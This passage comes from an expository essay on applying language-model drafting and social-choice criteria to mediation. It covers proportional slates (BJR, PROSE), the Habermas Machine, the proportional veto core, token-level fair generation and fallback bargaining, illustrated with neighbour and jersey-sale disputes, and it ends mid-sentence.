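About eight of the original participants most liked a sample statement that allowed abortion in the first trimester and restricted it afterwards. No statement on the final slate takes that position. BJR did not require one, because a group needs 20 people to have a claim to a statement. In a survey, it is reasonable to leave out their position to keep the summary short, but in a dispute those eight people might be the ones who refuse to sign.

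### Word budgets and imperfect queries

The original process fixes the number of statements in advance and puts no limit on their length. Its guarantee also assumes that the model's answers are perfect. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that models predict preferences poorly on the contested topics where the method would be most useful. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia address both problems in their 2025 extension.

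The user sets a total word count, B, instead of a number of statements. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia write in their conference slides that x per cent of the users should control about x per cent of the words. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so ten people who agree can claim a statement of 20 words. If nine people in ten hold one opinion, statements of that opinion should fill nine-tenths of the slate.

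The new version of BJR also allows for some error. A group S has a valid objection only if some option α, with length c(α), and some threshold θ meet these conditions:

- |S| ≥ d × ⌈c(α)n/B⌉
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ − b for everyone in S

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With d = 1 and b = 0, this is BJR with a word budget. A larger d means a group must be bigger to object, and a larger b means its members must be worse off.

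How large d and b have to be depends on the model's errors. As before, β is the largest error in a predicted score. The generative query can go wrong in three ways. It may find a statement with only a fraction γ of the largest possible number of supporters, overestimate by up to δ how much they like it, or consider only statements up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. The researchers included the last error because GPT-4o often wrote less than they allowed. They prove that their process satisfies the condition with

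b = 2β + δ and d = 1/(γμ)

If γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9, d is about 1.39, so a group would need 14 people instead of ten to have a claim to 20 words. If β and δ are both one point, b is 3, which is half of a six-point scale. The guarantee weakens gradually, but modest errors can remove most of it. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia also prove that no process could do much better on d or b in the worst case. In their simulations, which had 60 artificial voters and five issues, random errors did much less harm than the worst case would.

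To get this guarantee, the process starts with a high threshold for how much people must like a statement. It adds a statement only if the people who like it that much have a large enough combined share of the word limit to cover its length. It then removes those people from consideration, and when no more statements qualify, it lowers the threshold.

### PROSE against four baselines

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia built a working version with GPT-4o, called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which needs only some text from each person. They ran it on two sets of 80 reviews each of a birth control pill, one set of 80 reviews of a weight-loss drug, and comments by 41 people on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky.

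One baseline grouped people whose texts were similar and wrote a statement for each group. Two others asked GPT-4o for a slate in a single prompt, one with everyone's texts and the other with only the topic. The fourth was PROSE with five statements of unlimited length, as in the original method. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average score, from 1 to 6, that people would give their matched statement. The second is the share of 100 alternative statements that would give some group a valid objection under the exact version of BJR.

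| Method | Pill, all ratings equally common | Pill, only extreme and middling ratings | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 / 19% | 3.87 / 14% | 3.39 / 10% | 3.54 / 5% |
| PROSE, five statements | 3.05 / 31% | 3.11 / 34% | 3.20 / 20% | 2.76 / 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14 / 30% | 3.28 / 23% | 3.02 / 17% | 2.79 / 37% |
| One prompt with texts | 2.76 / 65% | 3.10 / 36% | 2.75 / 39% | 3.06 / 13% |
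| One prompt, topic only | 2.58 / 68% | 2.77 / 41% | 3.15 / 19% | 2.54 / 32% |

PROSE did best on both measures in all four datasets. Its lead in average score was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and both exceptions concerned the weight-loss drug. Its lead over the single-prompt baselines is probably understated, because the researchers matched people to those baselines' slates using the same scores they then reported. Doing the same for PROSE would typically have raised its average by about 15 per cent.

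But GPT-4o produced all the scores, and nobody who wrote a review or comment saw the results. The researchers used different prompts for scoring and for writing the slates, and checked the scoring prompt against real votes from Bowling Green. For 84 per cent of 51 users, it gave higher average scores to comments the user had voted for than to those the user had voted against, so the scores carry some information. Even by these scores, PROSE did not fully achieve BJR on any dataset.

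The slates were also repetitive. One had 14 statements about the pill, including "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down" and another that differed only in its last words. The final statement was just "Disappointing." Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia explain that, at a high threshold, a long statement that suits a whole camp narrowly fails to qualify, while a very short one qualifies by pleasing a few of the camp's members. By the time the threshold drops, those members have been removed, and the long statement no longer has enough supporters. With settlement plans, this could produce several fragments of an agreement instead of one complete plan that would have served the whole camp.

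### One dispute, one outcome

A dispute needs a single plan, because the bar cannot both keep its usual weekend hours and close at 11 every night. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* notes that a slate can protect minorities even if none of its statements is common ground, and looks instead for a single statement that no sufficiently large group can veto.

BJR can be applied to a single plan by setting k to 1, but it then demands very little. In the jersey dispute, n/k is 2, so only the buyer and seller together are numerous enough to object, and both are matched to the same plan w. They have a valid objection if some other plan gives both of them at least θ while w gives both less than θ. The highest θ that any plan can offer both is the best achievable minimum:

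m = max over α of min(u_buyer(α), u_seller(α))

So w violates BJR exactly when both parties score it below m. In the jersey example m is 61, from P3. Of the twelve plans, only P5 (55.5 and 50.5) and P10 (43 and 54) give both parties less than 61. P2 satisfies BJR, although it gives the buyer all 100 points and the seller only 15.

The two plans that BJR excludes, P5 and P10, are better than the average verdict for both parties, while seven of the ten it admits are worse than the average verdict for one party. BJR still excludes only P5 and P10 if we measure each party's gain over court instead of their total score. The best achievable minimum is then a gain of 25.5 points, again from P3.

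The greedy process does much better than this guarantee requires. With two people and one plan, its only query maximises the lower of their two scores, so it returns P3. A mediator who used the process would get a sensible plan because of the egalitarian rule inside the query, not because of BJR.

Asking for two plans makes matters worse. Each party is then large enough to deserve its own plan, so BJR requires each to be matched to its favourite. The slate has to be P2 and P11, the two sides' maximum demands. Fish and colleagues deliberately accept this kind of result. In one of their examples, two people each have a personal statement worth 3 to them and 0 to the other, and two shared statements are each worth 2 to both. BJR requires the two personal statements. Some older conditions favour the shared ones. The researchers worry that this would fill a summary with vague, inoffensive text,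 but in a dispute the shared options are the ones that could end it.

The bar's owner poses a further problem because no plan can take effect without her signature, but BJR would not guarantee a plan that represents her. It gives everyone an equal share of the slate, so if she joined the nine residents, she would be only one person in ten.

### What a slate is still good for

A slate is more useful for organising one side of a dispute before it negotiates with the other. The nine residents could use the three plans to identify their factions. They would see that the earlier-closing camp is really two groups, one that cares about weeknights and one that cares about every night, and could send someone from each to meet the owner. In a class action, a slate could show a judge that some members want something different from what the lead claimants are asking for. Repetition in a slate also shows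 how common a view is. If three out of five statements are similar, about 60 per cent of people hold that view.

The same repetition wastes space on a menu for negotiation. A mediator could merge near-identical plans and write the number of supporters next to each. The owner might then accept one plan or combine parts of several, such as soundproofing and an earlier closing time on weeknights. Small groups that BJR doesn't cover would need another way to be represented, such as a rule that lets any resident add a plan by hand.

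A slate could be the settlement itself if its items don't conflict. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia point out that their model also fits participatory budgeting, where residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget and the cost of an option is money instead of words. A settlement fund works similarly. If the bar agreed to spend $90,000 on reducing noise, each resident would control $10,000, and three who agreed could claim a $30,000 project. The researchers thought inventing suitable projects within a budget was beyond GPT-4o. Newer models may manage it, but someone would still have to check the prices.

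When the street needs a single plan, the slate can show what each group would give up. In the bar example, the combined plan closes the bar half an hour earlier and soundproofs the windows. Its minimum score of 55 is the highest of the four plans, but the greedy process never selects it. Compared with their own plans on the slate, the residents with early shifts would lose 35 points under the combined plan, those who come home late would lose 25, and the parents would lose 15. A mediator who wanted to improve the combined plan could start by asking the early-shift workers what would make their weeknights bearable.

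## Choosing one plan without overriding a minority

A slate lets each faction on the street have its own plan, but the bar can keep only one set of hours. Groups usually settle such questions by voting. The best-known system that combines language models with a vote is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to write statements that people with different opinions can all endorse.

### The Habermas Machine

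Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named the system after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like a mediator who meets each side separately, because participants write to it in private. A session goes as follows:

1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
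2. A language model writes 16 drafts of a group statement. Another model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
3. The system repeats this until it has four winning drafts. The participants rank these four themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
4. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
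5. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. If one draft beats every other, it wins. Sometimes no draft does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then uses chains of victories from one draft to another, and measures each chain's strength by its narrowest win.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, who received some training and a cash bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs. The machine's statements were also about 20 words longer, but participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after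 the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view.

The criticisms improved the statements. In three cohorts, participants chose the revised version over the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. Because people might prefer whatever they see last, the researchers also asked a new group to compare statements that used the criticisms with statements that ignored them. This group ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

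Group members also came to agree more. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points. In one cohort, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. When people only read each other's opinions, agreement did not change. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results.

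The researchers converted opinions and statements into numbers that represent their meaning, then estimated each side's weight in the statements. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the criticisms gave them slightly more than their share. People's own opinions more often shifted toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

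Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed highly. The choice of voting rule therefore matters. They add that designers could replace the rule with one that gives minorities more influence.

Later work has raised doubts about the drafts as well as the vote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising public opinions and found that they tended to under-represent minority positions. A voting rule can't correct this if every draft leaves the minority out. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the free exchange of reasons that Habermas valued. This matters less in a dispute,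 where people come to a mediator because they want an agreement. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, a different prompt could also make the machine list areas of disagreement, which a mediator would find useful before drafting anything.

Tessler and colleagues mention contract negotiation and conflict resolution as possible uses. Their participants discussed public policy, though, not disputes of their own.

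### How a slim majority can win everything

The minority's weight of 0.29 is an average over many groups, so it doesn't protect the minority in any particular group. Chooi, Gölz, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang make this objection in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, arguing that the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground because a bare majority can use it to override everyone else.

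Suppose a tenth resident joins the nine who complained about the bar. Seven of the ten want it to close as early as possible, and three come home late and want soundproofing. A model writes ten drafts. Under Draft 1, the bar closes at 9:30 p.m. and gets no soundproofing. Each later draft adds soundproofing and lets the bar stay open half an hour longer, up to Draft 10, under which it closes at 2 a.m. The seven rank the drafts from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), and the three rank them in the opposite order.

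Draft 1 beats every other draft by seven votes to three, so the Schulze method picks it, although it is the worst possible draft for three people. The method would still pick it if it won each comparison by six votes to four, or by 51 to 49 among 100 residents.

Tessler and colleagues had a good reason for choosing the Schulze method: language models often write near-duplicate drafts, which can split a vote. If six residents want earlier closing but the model offers three almost identical closing plans, each may get two first choices, and a soundproofing plan with four first choices then wins. The Schulze method is clone-proof, meaning that adding copies of a draft can't hurt that draft's chances or help its rivals, provided every voter ranks the copies next to each other.

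Chooi and colleagues reply that this property can itself harm a minority. A model might write 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and slightly more than half prefer the insult, a clone-proof rule treats the 99 as one statement, and the insult wins. Because the model almost always writes something neutral, they see a reason to let the minority block the rare exception. They also point out that the guarantee doesn't apply if even one voter ranks another statement between two near-copies, because the copies then no longer count as clones.

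The reply is convincing about the insult, but duplicates remain a problem. If neutral drafts gain an advantage from being more numerous, anyone who can add drafts can change the result.

### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues propose the proportional veto core (PVC), a criterion that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The PVC consists of the options that no group can block, where every group can block a share of the options in proportion to its size. A group with 30 per cent of the people can block an option if all its members prefer more than 70 per cent of the options to it, while for a group with 70 per cent of the people, more than 30 per cent of the options is enough.

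To block one of the bar's ten drafts, the three residents who come home late need to prefer at least eight of the other drafts to it. The other seven residents need to prefer at least four.

| Draft | Drafts the three prefer to it | Drafts the seven prefer to it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (closes 9:30) | 9 | 0 | The three block it |
| 2 (closes 10:00) | 8 | 1 | The three block it |
| 3 (closes 10:30) | 7 | 2 | Survives |
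| 4 (closes 11:00) | 6 | 3 | Survives |
| 5 (closes 11:30) | 5 | 4 | The seven block it |
| 6 to 10 (midnight to 2:00) | 4 or fewer | 5 or more | The seven block them |

The majority still gets a fairly early closing time, but the minority moves the result about three-tenths of the way towards its favourite. If the residents split five to five, only Drafts 5 and 6 would remain.

When several drafts remain, Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing among them by Borda count, which gives each draft more points the higher people rank it. Borda count favours Draft 3 here because seven of the ten residents prefer it to Draft 4.

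A language model can keep writing drafts indefinitely, so "70 per cent of the options" needs a new meaning. Chooi and colleagues measure a set of drafts by the probability that the model's next draft will belong to it. They also add a small allowance, ε, which makes blocking harder. A group T, out of n people, can block draft a if there is a set of drafts S such that

- everyone in T prefers every draft in S to a, and
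- μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

Here μ(S) is the probability that a new draft falls in S. The ε-PVC is the set of drafts that no group can block. With ε at 0.05, a group with 30 per cent of the people can block a draft only if its members prefer more than 75 per cent of what the model would write to that draft.

Without the allowance, the core can be empty. Suppose the drafts are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and everyone prefers higher numbers. Everyone would then prefer the next draft to whichever one the group picks, and together they can block the pick. With any positive ε, the model has a probability of at least ε of writing a draft that no group can block.

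The allowance can also be used to grade drafts. A draft's critical ε is the smallest ε at which nobody can block it, so a lower value means the draft is closer to common ground. If the bar's ten drafts are equally likely, Draft 1 has a critical ε of 0.2, because the three residents prefer 90 per cent of the drafts to it and need only 70 per cent to block it. Draft 10 has a critical ε of 0.6, and Drafts 3 and 4 each have a critical ε of zero.

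### Taking turns to veto

Finding a draft in the core is simple when there are few drafts. The residents take turns, each removing the remaining draft they like least, until one is left.

With ten drafts, nine residents get a turn. If the one who misses out is among the seven, the other six remove Drafts 5 to 10, the three remove Drafts 1 to 3, and Draft 4 wins. If one of the three misses out, the seven remove Drafts 4 to 10, the other two remove Drafts 1 and 2, and Draft 3 wins. The order of turns makes no difference here.

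To see why the winner is always in the core, suppose that all three late-returning residents took a turn removing a draft. The eventual winner was still available each time, so each resident removed a draft they liked less than the winner. Excluding those three drafts and the winner itself leaves at most six that all three residents could prefer to the winner. They would need eight to block it, and the same reasoning applies to any group.

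Residents don't have to rank all the drafts. A resident can find their least favourite by comparing two drafts, keeping the worse one, and comparing that with the next. The first resident makes nine comparisons and the last makes one, for 45 in total. Chooi and colleagues prove that for any method, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the number of voters times the number of drafts.

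For a large population and an endless supply of drafts, the algorithm takes a random sample of drafts and has a randomly chosen person remove one draft at each step. To end up in the ε-PVC with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to start with

τ = (8/ε²) log[(32/(ε²δ)) log(32/(ε²δ))]

drafts. Neither the size of the population nor the kind of drafts the model tends to write affects this number. The proof shows that a random sample of drafts and voters will probably reproduce every objection that matters. If some group in the population can block a draft by more than the allowance, members of that group will probably make up a similar share of the sample, and so will the drafts they prefer.

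However, with ε at 0.1 and a 95 per cent chance of success, the formula gives about 10,800 drafts, each of which somebody must remove. Halving ε to 0.05 raises this to about 48,000. Writing a good draft is much easier than identifying one, since 30 drafts are enough for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one good draft when ε is 0.1.

Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth of order 1/ε². Suppose that half the voters prefer draft A, half prefer draft B, and the model writes only these two drafts. If the model writes A slightly more than half the time, A's supporters can block B, but B's supporters can't block A. If it writes B slightly more often, the positions reverse. An algorithm that finds the right draft must therefore work out which one the model writes more often. This is like working out which way a coin is slightly biased, and the number of tosses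 needed grows with the square of 1/ε. A similar argument, with a nearly even split of voters instead of drafts, shows that the algorithm also needs on the order of 1/ε² answers from people.

These bounds cover the worst case, in which two outcomes are almost equally well supported. In practice, far fewer drafts may be enough.

### Schulze, plurality and GPT on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested this with simulated people. For each of six political topics, they gave a GPT model descriptions of 100 imaginary Americans and had it write a statement for each person, then rank all 100 statements from each person's point of view. They ran each voting rule on only 20 of the statements and 20 of the voters, then calculated the winner's critical ε using all 100 of each.

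They compared a version of the veto rule with Borda count, the Schulze method, plurality (which counts only first choices) and instant run-off (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices). They also asked GPT to write a new common-ground statement, giving it varying amounts of information. The table gives the average critical ε as a percentage for the three most polarising topics, and for abortion when all the voters were conservatives.

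| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | Abortion, conservatives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.05 | – |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.30 | – |
| Instant run-off | 2.03 | 2.33 | 0.63 | – |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 4.60 | 1.58 | – |
| GPT, told only the topic | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 27.75 |
| GPT, shown 20 statements | 0.55 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 23.13 |
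| GPT, statements and rankings | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 19.80 |
| GPT, descriptions of 20 voters | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 10.65 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 1.08 | 0.82 | 17.51 |

The veto rule did almost perfectly with only 20 drafts. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random, probably because a statement can get the most first choices while most of the other voters dislike it.

The Schulze method did much worse than the veto rule, but its average critical ε on abortion was still only about one percentage point, so the typical winner was close to common ground. Its occasional failures were more serious. At the 99th percentile on abortion, its critical ε was 14.3 per cent, compared with 1.6 for the veto rule. A minority that has to live with the result would care more about those cases than about the average.

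The experiment may also understate the differences between the rules. The researchers prompted GPT to look for common ground and write "bridging" statements, so most of the options were already moderate. Drafts that favour one side, like the parties' own opening demands, would give a majority more opportunity to impose something extreme. The standard rules did rank in the same order when the researchers repeated the comparison on ballots from real people, including those from the Habermas Machine experiments, with Borda count best and plurality worst.

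The last column is the most relevant to disputes. When the voters were a cross-section of the public, GPT could predict what would count as common ground without any information about them. When they were all conservatives, its statements on abortion were worse than a randomly chosen one unless it was given descriptions of the voters. Even with the descriptions, its critical ε was about 80 times that of the veto rule. Ten neighbours or forty creditors aren't a cross-section of the public either, so a mediator who asks a model for a fair compromise shouldn't assume that the result will be fair to the group.

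### Fairness one word at a time

Both the Habermas Machine and the veto rule choose among finished drafts. Blair and Larson argue in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that this leaves too much to the model, which determines what the drafts say before anyone can apply a fairness rule, so they apply the rule while the model is still writing.

Blair and Larson prompt the model separately with each participant's opinion and measure how probable each possible next token is. They treat a token that is probable given someone's opinion as one that person would like. A person's utility for a text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, given that person's opinion.

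In their example, two people answer a question about the future of energy. One wants solar power and the other wants nuclear. The statement begins "We should" and has four possible endings.

| Completion | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
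| Invest in clean energy, with solar first | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The egalitarian rule looks only at the last column, so it picks the diverse portfolio.

Blair and Larson also consider lotteries, in which the group agrees on probabilities and then draws one text at random. Their criterion for a fair lottery is the ex-ante core ("ex ante" means before the draw). Each group of people controls a share of the probability equal to its share of the population. A lottery p is in the core if no group S, out of N people, could use its share on another lottery p′ and do at least as well for all its members and better for at least one. In symbols, S can object if

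(|S|/|N|) × Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for everyone in S, with a strict inequality for at least one of them

where Uᵢ(p) is person i's average utility under the lottery. Any lottery that maximises the product of everyone's average utilities is in the core, so Blair and Larson look for that one.

In the energy example, this lottery gives the diverse portfolio a probability of 100 per cent, because both people prefer it to everything else. The criteria disagree only if that option is missing. The egalitarian rule would then choose nuclear power, where the lower of the two utilities, the solar supporter's, is 0.20. But the solar supporter controls half the probability and could assign it to the solar text, for an average utility of at least 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245. Because that is more than 0.20, choosing nuclear power for certain is outside the core. The lottery with the highest product of utilities gives solar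 about 31 per cent and nuclear 69 per cent. The solar supporter then averages 0.29 and the nuclear supporter 0.46, and neither could do better using only their own half of the probability.

The guarantee applies only if the computer can list all the possible texts. With two choices at each of 50 steps, there are over a quadrillion. Blair and Larson therefore group tokens into longer chunks so that there are fewer texts to consider. The lottery is still in the core relative to the texts that remain. But Blair and Larson prove that it can be worse than the best lottery over all texts by any factor, because the chunks may exclude the one text that everybody likes.

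They have no guarantee for a single statement. They use beam search, which keeps the few most promising partial texts at each step and extends them, judging each by its utility for the least satisfied person. Choosing the single best token each time would encourage vague wording, since a noncommittal word is unlikely to offend anyone.

### Beam search against the Habermas Machine

Blair and Larson compared beam search with the Habermas Machine on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They scored each statement by egalitarian perplexity, where lower is better. This measures how unlikely the text is under a language model given the least satisfied person's opinion.

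| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking a few tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine rebuilt with Llama 3.1 8B | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

The comparison favours the two search methods, which are designed to minimise this score. The original machine used a different language model, Chinchilla, and Llama would probably assign a low probability to another model's wording whatever its content.

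The texts give more reason for doubt. Five participants were asked whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. Two said yes, two said no, and one thought most Western countries were doing comparatively well. The beam-search statement takes one side, opening with "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", yet beam search had the best average score on this question. The score seems to depend on how natural the wording is to a model at least as much as on agreement with the participants.

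Further tests in the paper's appendix used another model, Gemma 2 9B, and had GPT-4.1 rank six methods on behalf of each participant. The researchers recorded each method's worst rank from any participant. Writing 50 complete drafts and keeping the one with the best score for the least satisfied person did best, with an average worst rank of 3.33, compared with 5.07 for beam search and 5.40 for the rebuilt Habermas Machine. This method also had the lowest perplexity.

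A mediator can therefore get most of the benefit by writing many drafts and judging each by how well it treats the person it serves worst. This method is also easier to explain to the parties than a calculation over tokens. Multiplying probabilities works badly for contracts because every extra clause lowers the product, so a complete plan would score below a vague one. Blair and Larson recommend treating the output as material for discussion, not as a binding decision.

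### Would a lottery be acceptable in a dispute?

A lottery over plans can be fair before the draw but still produce a very unfair result. If two siblings both want their mother's piano and neither wants money, a coin toss gives each an equal chance, but the loser gets nothing.

People often settle to avoid this kind of risk. The buyer and seller in the jersey dispute already face something like a lottery if they go to court. Tossing a coin between their favourite plans, P2 and P11, would give them average utilities of 56.5 and 57.5. That is better than the average verdict, but P3 gives them 70 and 61 for certain. Of all possible lotteries over the twelve plans, the one that maximises the product of their utilities always selects P3.

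A draw also creates a problem of consent. If the parties can still refuse the plan afterwards, the loser often will, especially if they could do better in court. The parties would therefore have to commit before the draw, and even someone who agreed to a fair procedure may resent carrying out a plan that ignores everything they asked for.

Dividing the item or taking turns with it can often replace the draw. The judge in *Popov v. Hayashi* had the fans sell the baseball and split the money. Siblings could each have the piano for a share of the year equal to their probability of winning it in the draw. A random draw makes most sense for small matters that cannot be divided, such as who gets first choice of holiday dates. It works best as one clause in a plan whose other terms are certain.

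### What one person in ten can count on

The criteria differ most in how they treat someone who stands alone. Suppose nine residents agree and one doesn't.

| Criterion | Protection for the one | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze method | None if the nine share a favourite | Everyone's ranking of the drafts |
| Proportional veto core | Can block drafts that are worse for them than over 90 per cent of the supply | Each person's least favourite among the drafts left, and a supply that everyone accepts as fair |
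| Egalitarian rule | No other draft would raise the lowest score in the group | Scores that mean the same for everyone |
| Ex-ante core | On average, at least a tenth of the score of their favourite draft | Scores for every possible draft, and willingness to accept a draw |

BJR, the guarantee for slates, would give the lone resident nothing on a slate of fewer than ten plans.

The protection the veto core gives a minority depends on how many drafts there are. With ten drafts, one person in a group of ten can't block any of them, because blocking a draft would require preferring more than nine others to it, and there are only nine others. With 100 drafts, the same person can block the nine they like least. If the allowance ε is 0.1 or more, a group with a tenth of the people can never block anything, so a mediator who uses the approximate version should set ε well below the share of the smallest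 group that needs protection.

The egalitarian rule protects the lone resident best, but it also gives that person the most reason to exaggerate, because the plan is chosen to satisfy whoever claims to find nearly every option unbearable. Tessler, Evans and colleagues give this incentive as a reason for using rankings in the Habermas Machine, after an earlier version tried scores. They also doubt that anyone can weigh the strength of one person's preference against another's. The ex-ante core avoids that comparison, since multiplying all of one person's scores by ten doesn't change who can object. The scores still need a meaningful zero, because the core compares fractions of each person's score.

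For the ten residents, the veto rule is probably the best of these. It requires only simple choices, it does not rely on anyone's scores, and a mediator can explain it in a minute. But like BJR, it would give the bar's owner too little say. As one person in eleven, she could block only the drafts that are worse for her than about 91 per cent of the others. It makes more sense to let the residents settle on their own position first, and then treat them and the owner as two parties with an equal say.

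## Choosing a plan for two parties

Once the ten residents have settled on a position, they and the bar's owner are two parties with one vote each, and two votes can't produce a majority. Most lawsuits have the same structure, so recommending a single plan requires a criterion other than voting. Some criteria use only each party's ranking of the plans, while others use how much each party gains compared with going to court.

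### Moving down two lists

In fallback bargaining, each party starts by accepting only its favourite plan. If the favourites differ, both parties also accept their second choices, then their third choices, and so on until they both accept some plan. Brams and Kilgour analysed the procedure in *Fallback Bargaining* (2001). Kıbrıs and Sertel call its outcome the unanimity compromise in *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives* (2006). If each plan is judged by the worse of the two ranks the parties give it, the outcome is the plan or plans that do best.

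The jersey scores give these rankings:

| Step | Buyer also accepts | Seller also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P2 (100) | P11 (100) |
| 2 | P4 (86) | P12 (84) |
| 3 | P1 (84) | P7 (80.5) |
| 4 | P6 (71.5) | P9 (70) |
| 5 | P3 (70) | P8 (64.5) |
| 6 | P8 (57.5) | P3 (61) |
| 7 | P5 (55.5) | P10 (54) |
| 8 | P10 (43) | P5 (50.5) |
| 9 | P7 (41.5) | P4 (45) |
| 10 | P12 (29) | P6 (34.5) |
| 11 | P9 (27) | P1 (31) |
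| 12 | P11 (13) | P2 (15) |

After five steps, the buyer's and seller's lists have no plans in common. At the sixth, the buyer adds P8, which the seller already accepts, and the seller adds P3, which the buyer already accepts. The procedure stops there with two plans left, P3 and P8.

The procedure never leaves more than two plans, provided neither party ranks two plans equally. Each party adds only one plan to its acceptable list per step, and any plan that becomes acceptable to both must be one of those two additions. With twelve plans, the procedure stops by the seventh step because two lists of seven must overlap, so neither party gets one of its five worst plans.

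The proportional veto core, the criterion that protected the late-returning residents, gives the same result here. Each party is half of the group, so it can block a plan if it prefers more than half of the twelve plans to it. The buyer can therefore block P10, P7, P12, P9 and P11, and the seller can block P5, P4, P6, P1 and P2, which leaves P3 and P8. The two criteria can differ when the parties' tastes overlap more, because three or more plans may then remain in the core.

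Kıbrıs and Sertel prove that the unanimity compromise is the only rule with the following properties. It ignores the names of the plans and of the parties, and it never picks a plan if another is better for both. If a new plan becomes available that both parties prefer to the worst plan chosen so far, the worst case improves for both. When the chosen plans are equally good for both parties by rank, a change in one party's ranking doesn't affect the choice as long as it leaves the relative standing of the chosen plans intact.

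Legal practice already uses rankings to choose people, though not plans. *Mechanisms to Appoint Arbitrator Panels or Sets of Judges by Compromise* (Barberà and Coelho, 2024) describes how JAMS, the mediation and arbitration provider, fills a panel of three. JAMS sends both sides at least ten names, each side may strike three and ranks the rest, and the three candidates with the best combined ranking are appointed. This can produce a panel when both sides would have preferred a different one. *Compromising on Compromise Rules* (Coelho and Barberà, 2021) offers procedures that reach the unanimity compromise even when the parties act strategically.

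### How the list changes the ranking

Ranks can't separate P3 from P8, because P3 is the buyer's fifth choice and the seller's sixth, and P8 is the reverse. A plan's rank also depends on which other plans are on the list.

Five of the twelve plans (P1, P5, P6, P9 and P10) are each worse for both parties than some other plan, so a mediator might reasonably delete them before asking for rankings. Among the remaining seven, both parties rank P8 fourth, while the buyer ranks P3 third and the seller ranks it fifth. Both rank-based criteria now select only P8, so the deletion removes the buyer's chance of getting P3.

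Adding a bad plan can have a similar effect. Suppose the list gains a version of P8 with pointless paperwork that makes it slightly worse for both parties. The seller still prefers it to P3, so P3 drops to seventh in the seller's ranking and P8 wins. De Clippel and Eliaz (2009), in *Reason-Based Choice*, show that under the unanimity compromise, whenever a new plan is worse for both parties than one of the chosen plans, only the chosen plans that both parties prefer to it stay chosen. They regard this as a strength in a theory of individual choice, because people who can't decide between two flats tend to favour one of them after seeing an inferior version of it. But it is a defect in a mediator's procedure, especially if one party supplies the drafts.

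A language model can keep writing plans indefinitely, and "sixth best" means little on an endless list. In *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) instead give each plan a score for each party, which is the proportion of all possible plans that the party considers no better. They then choose the plan whose lower score is highest. If only the refund is in dispute and it can be any percentage, a 30 per cent refund scores 30 per cent for the buyer and 70 per cent for the seller. A half refund scores 50 per cent for both, so it is the compromise. Somebody still has to decide how to weight the possible plans. Weighting them by how often a language model would write each one would make the result depend on that model's tendencies.

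### Measuring the gains

Moving from P8 to P3 gives the buyer 12.5 points and costs the seller 3.5. Rankings leave this out, but three standard rules from bargaining theory take it into account. Write u for a party's score under a plan, d for its score at the disagreement point, and m for the most it can get from any plan that the other party also prefers to court. With b for the buyer and s for the seller, the rules choose the plan with the highest value of

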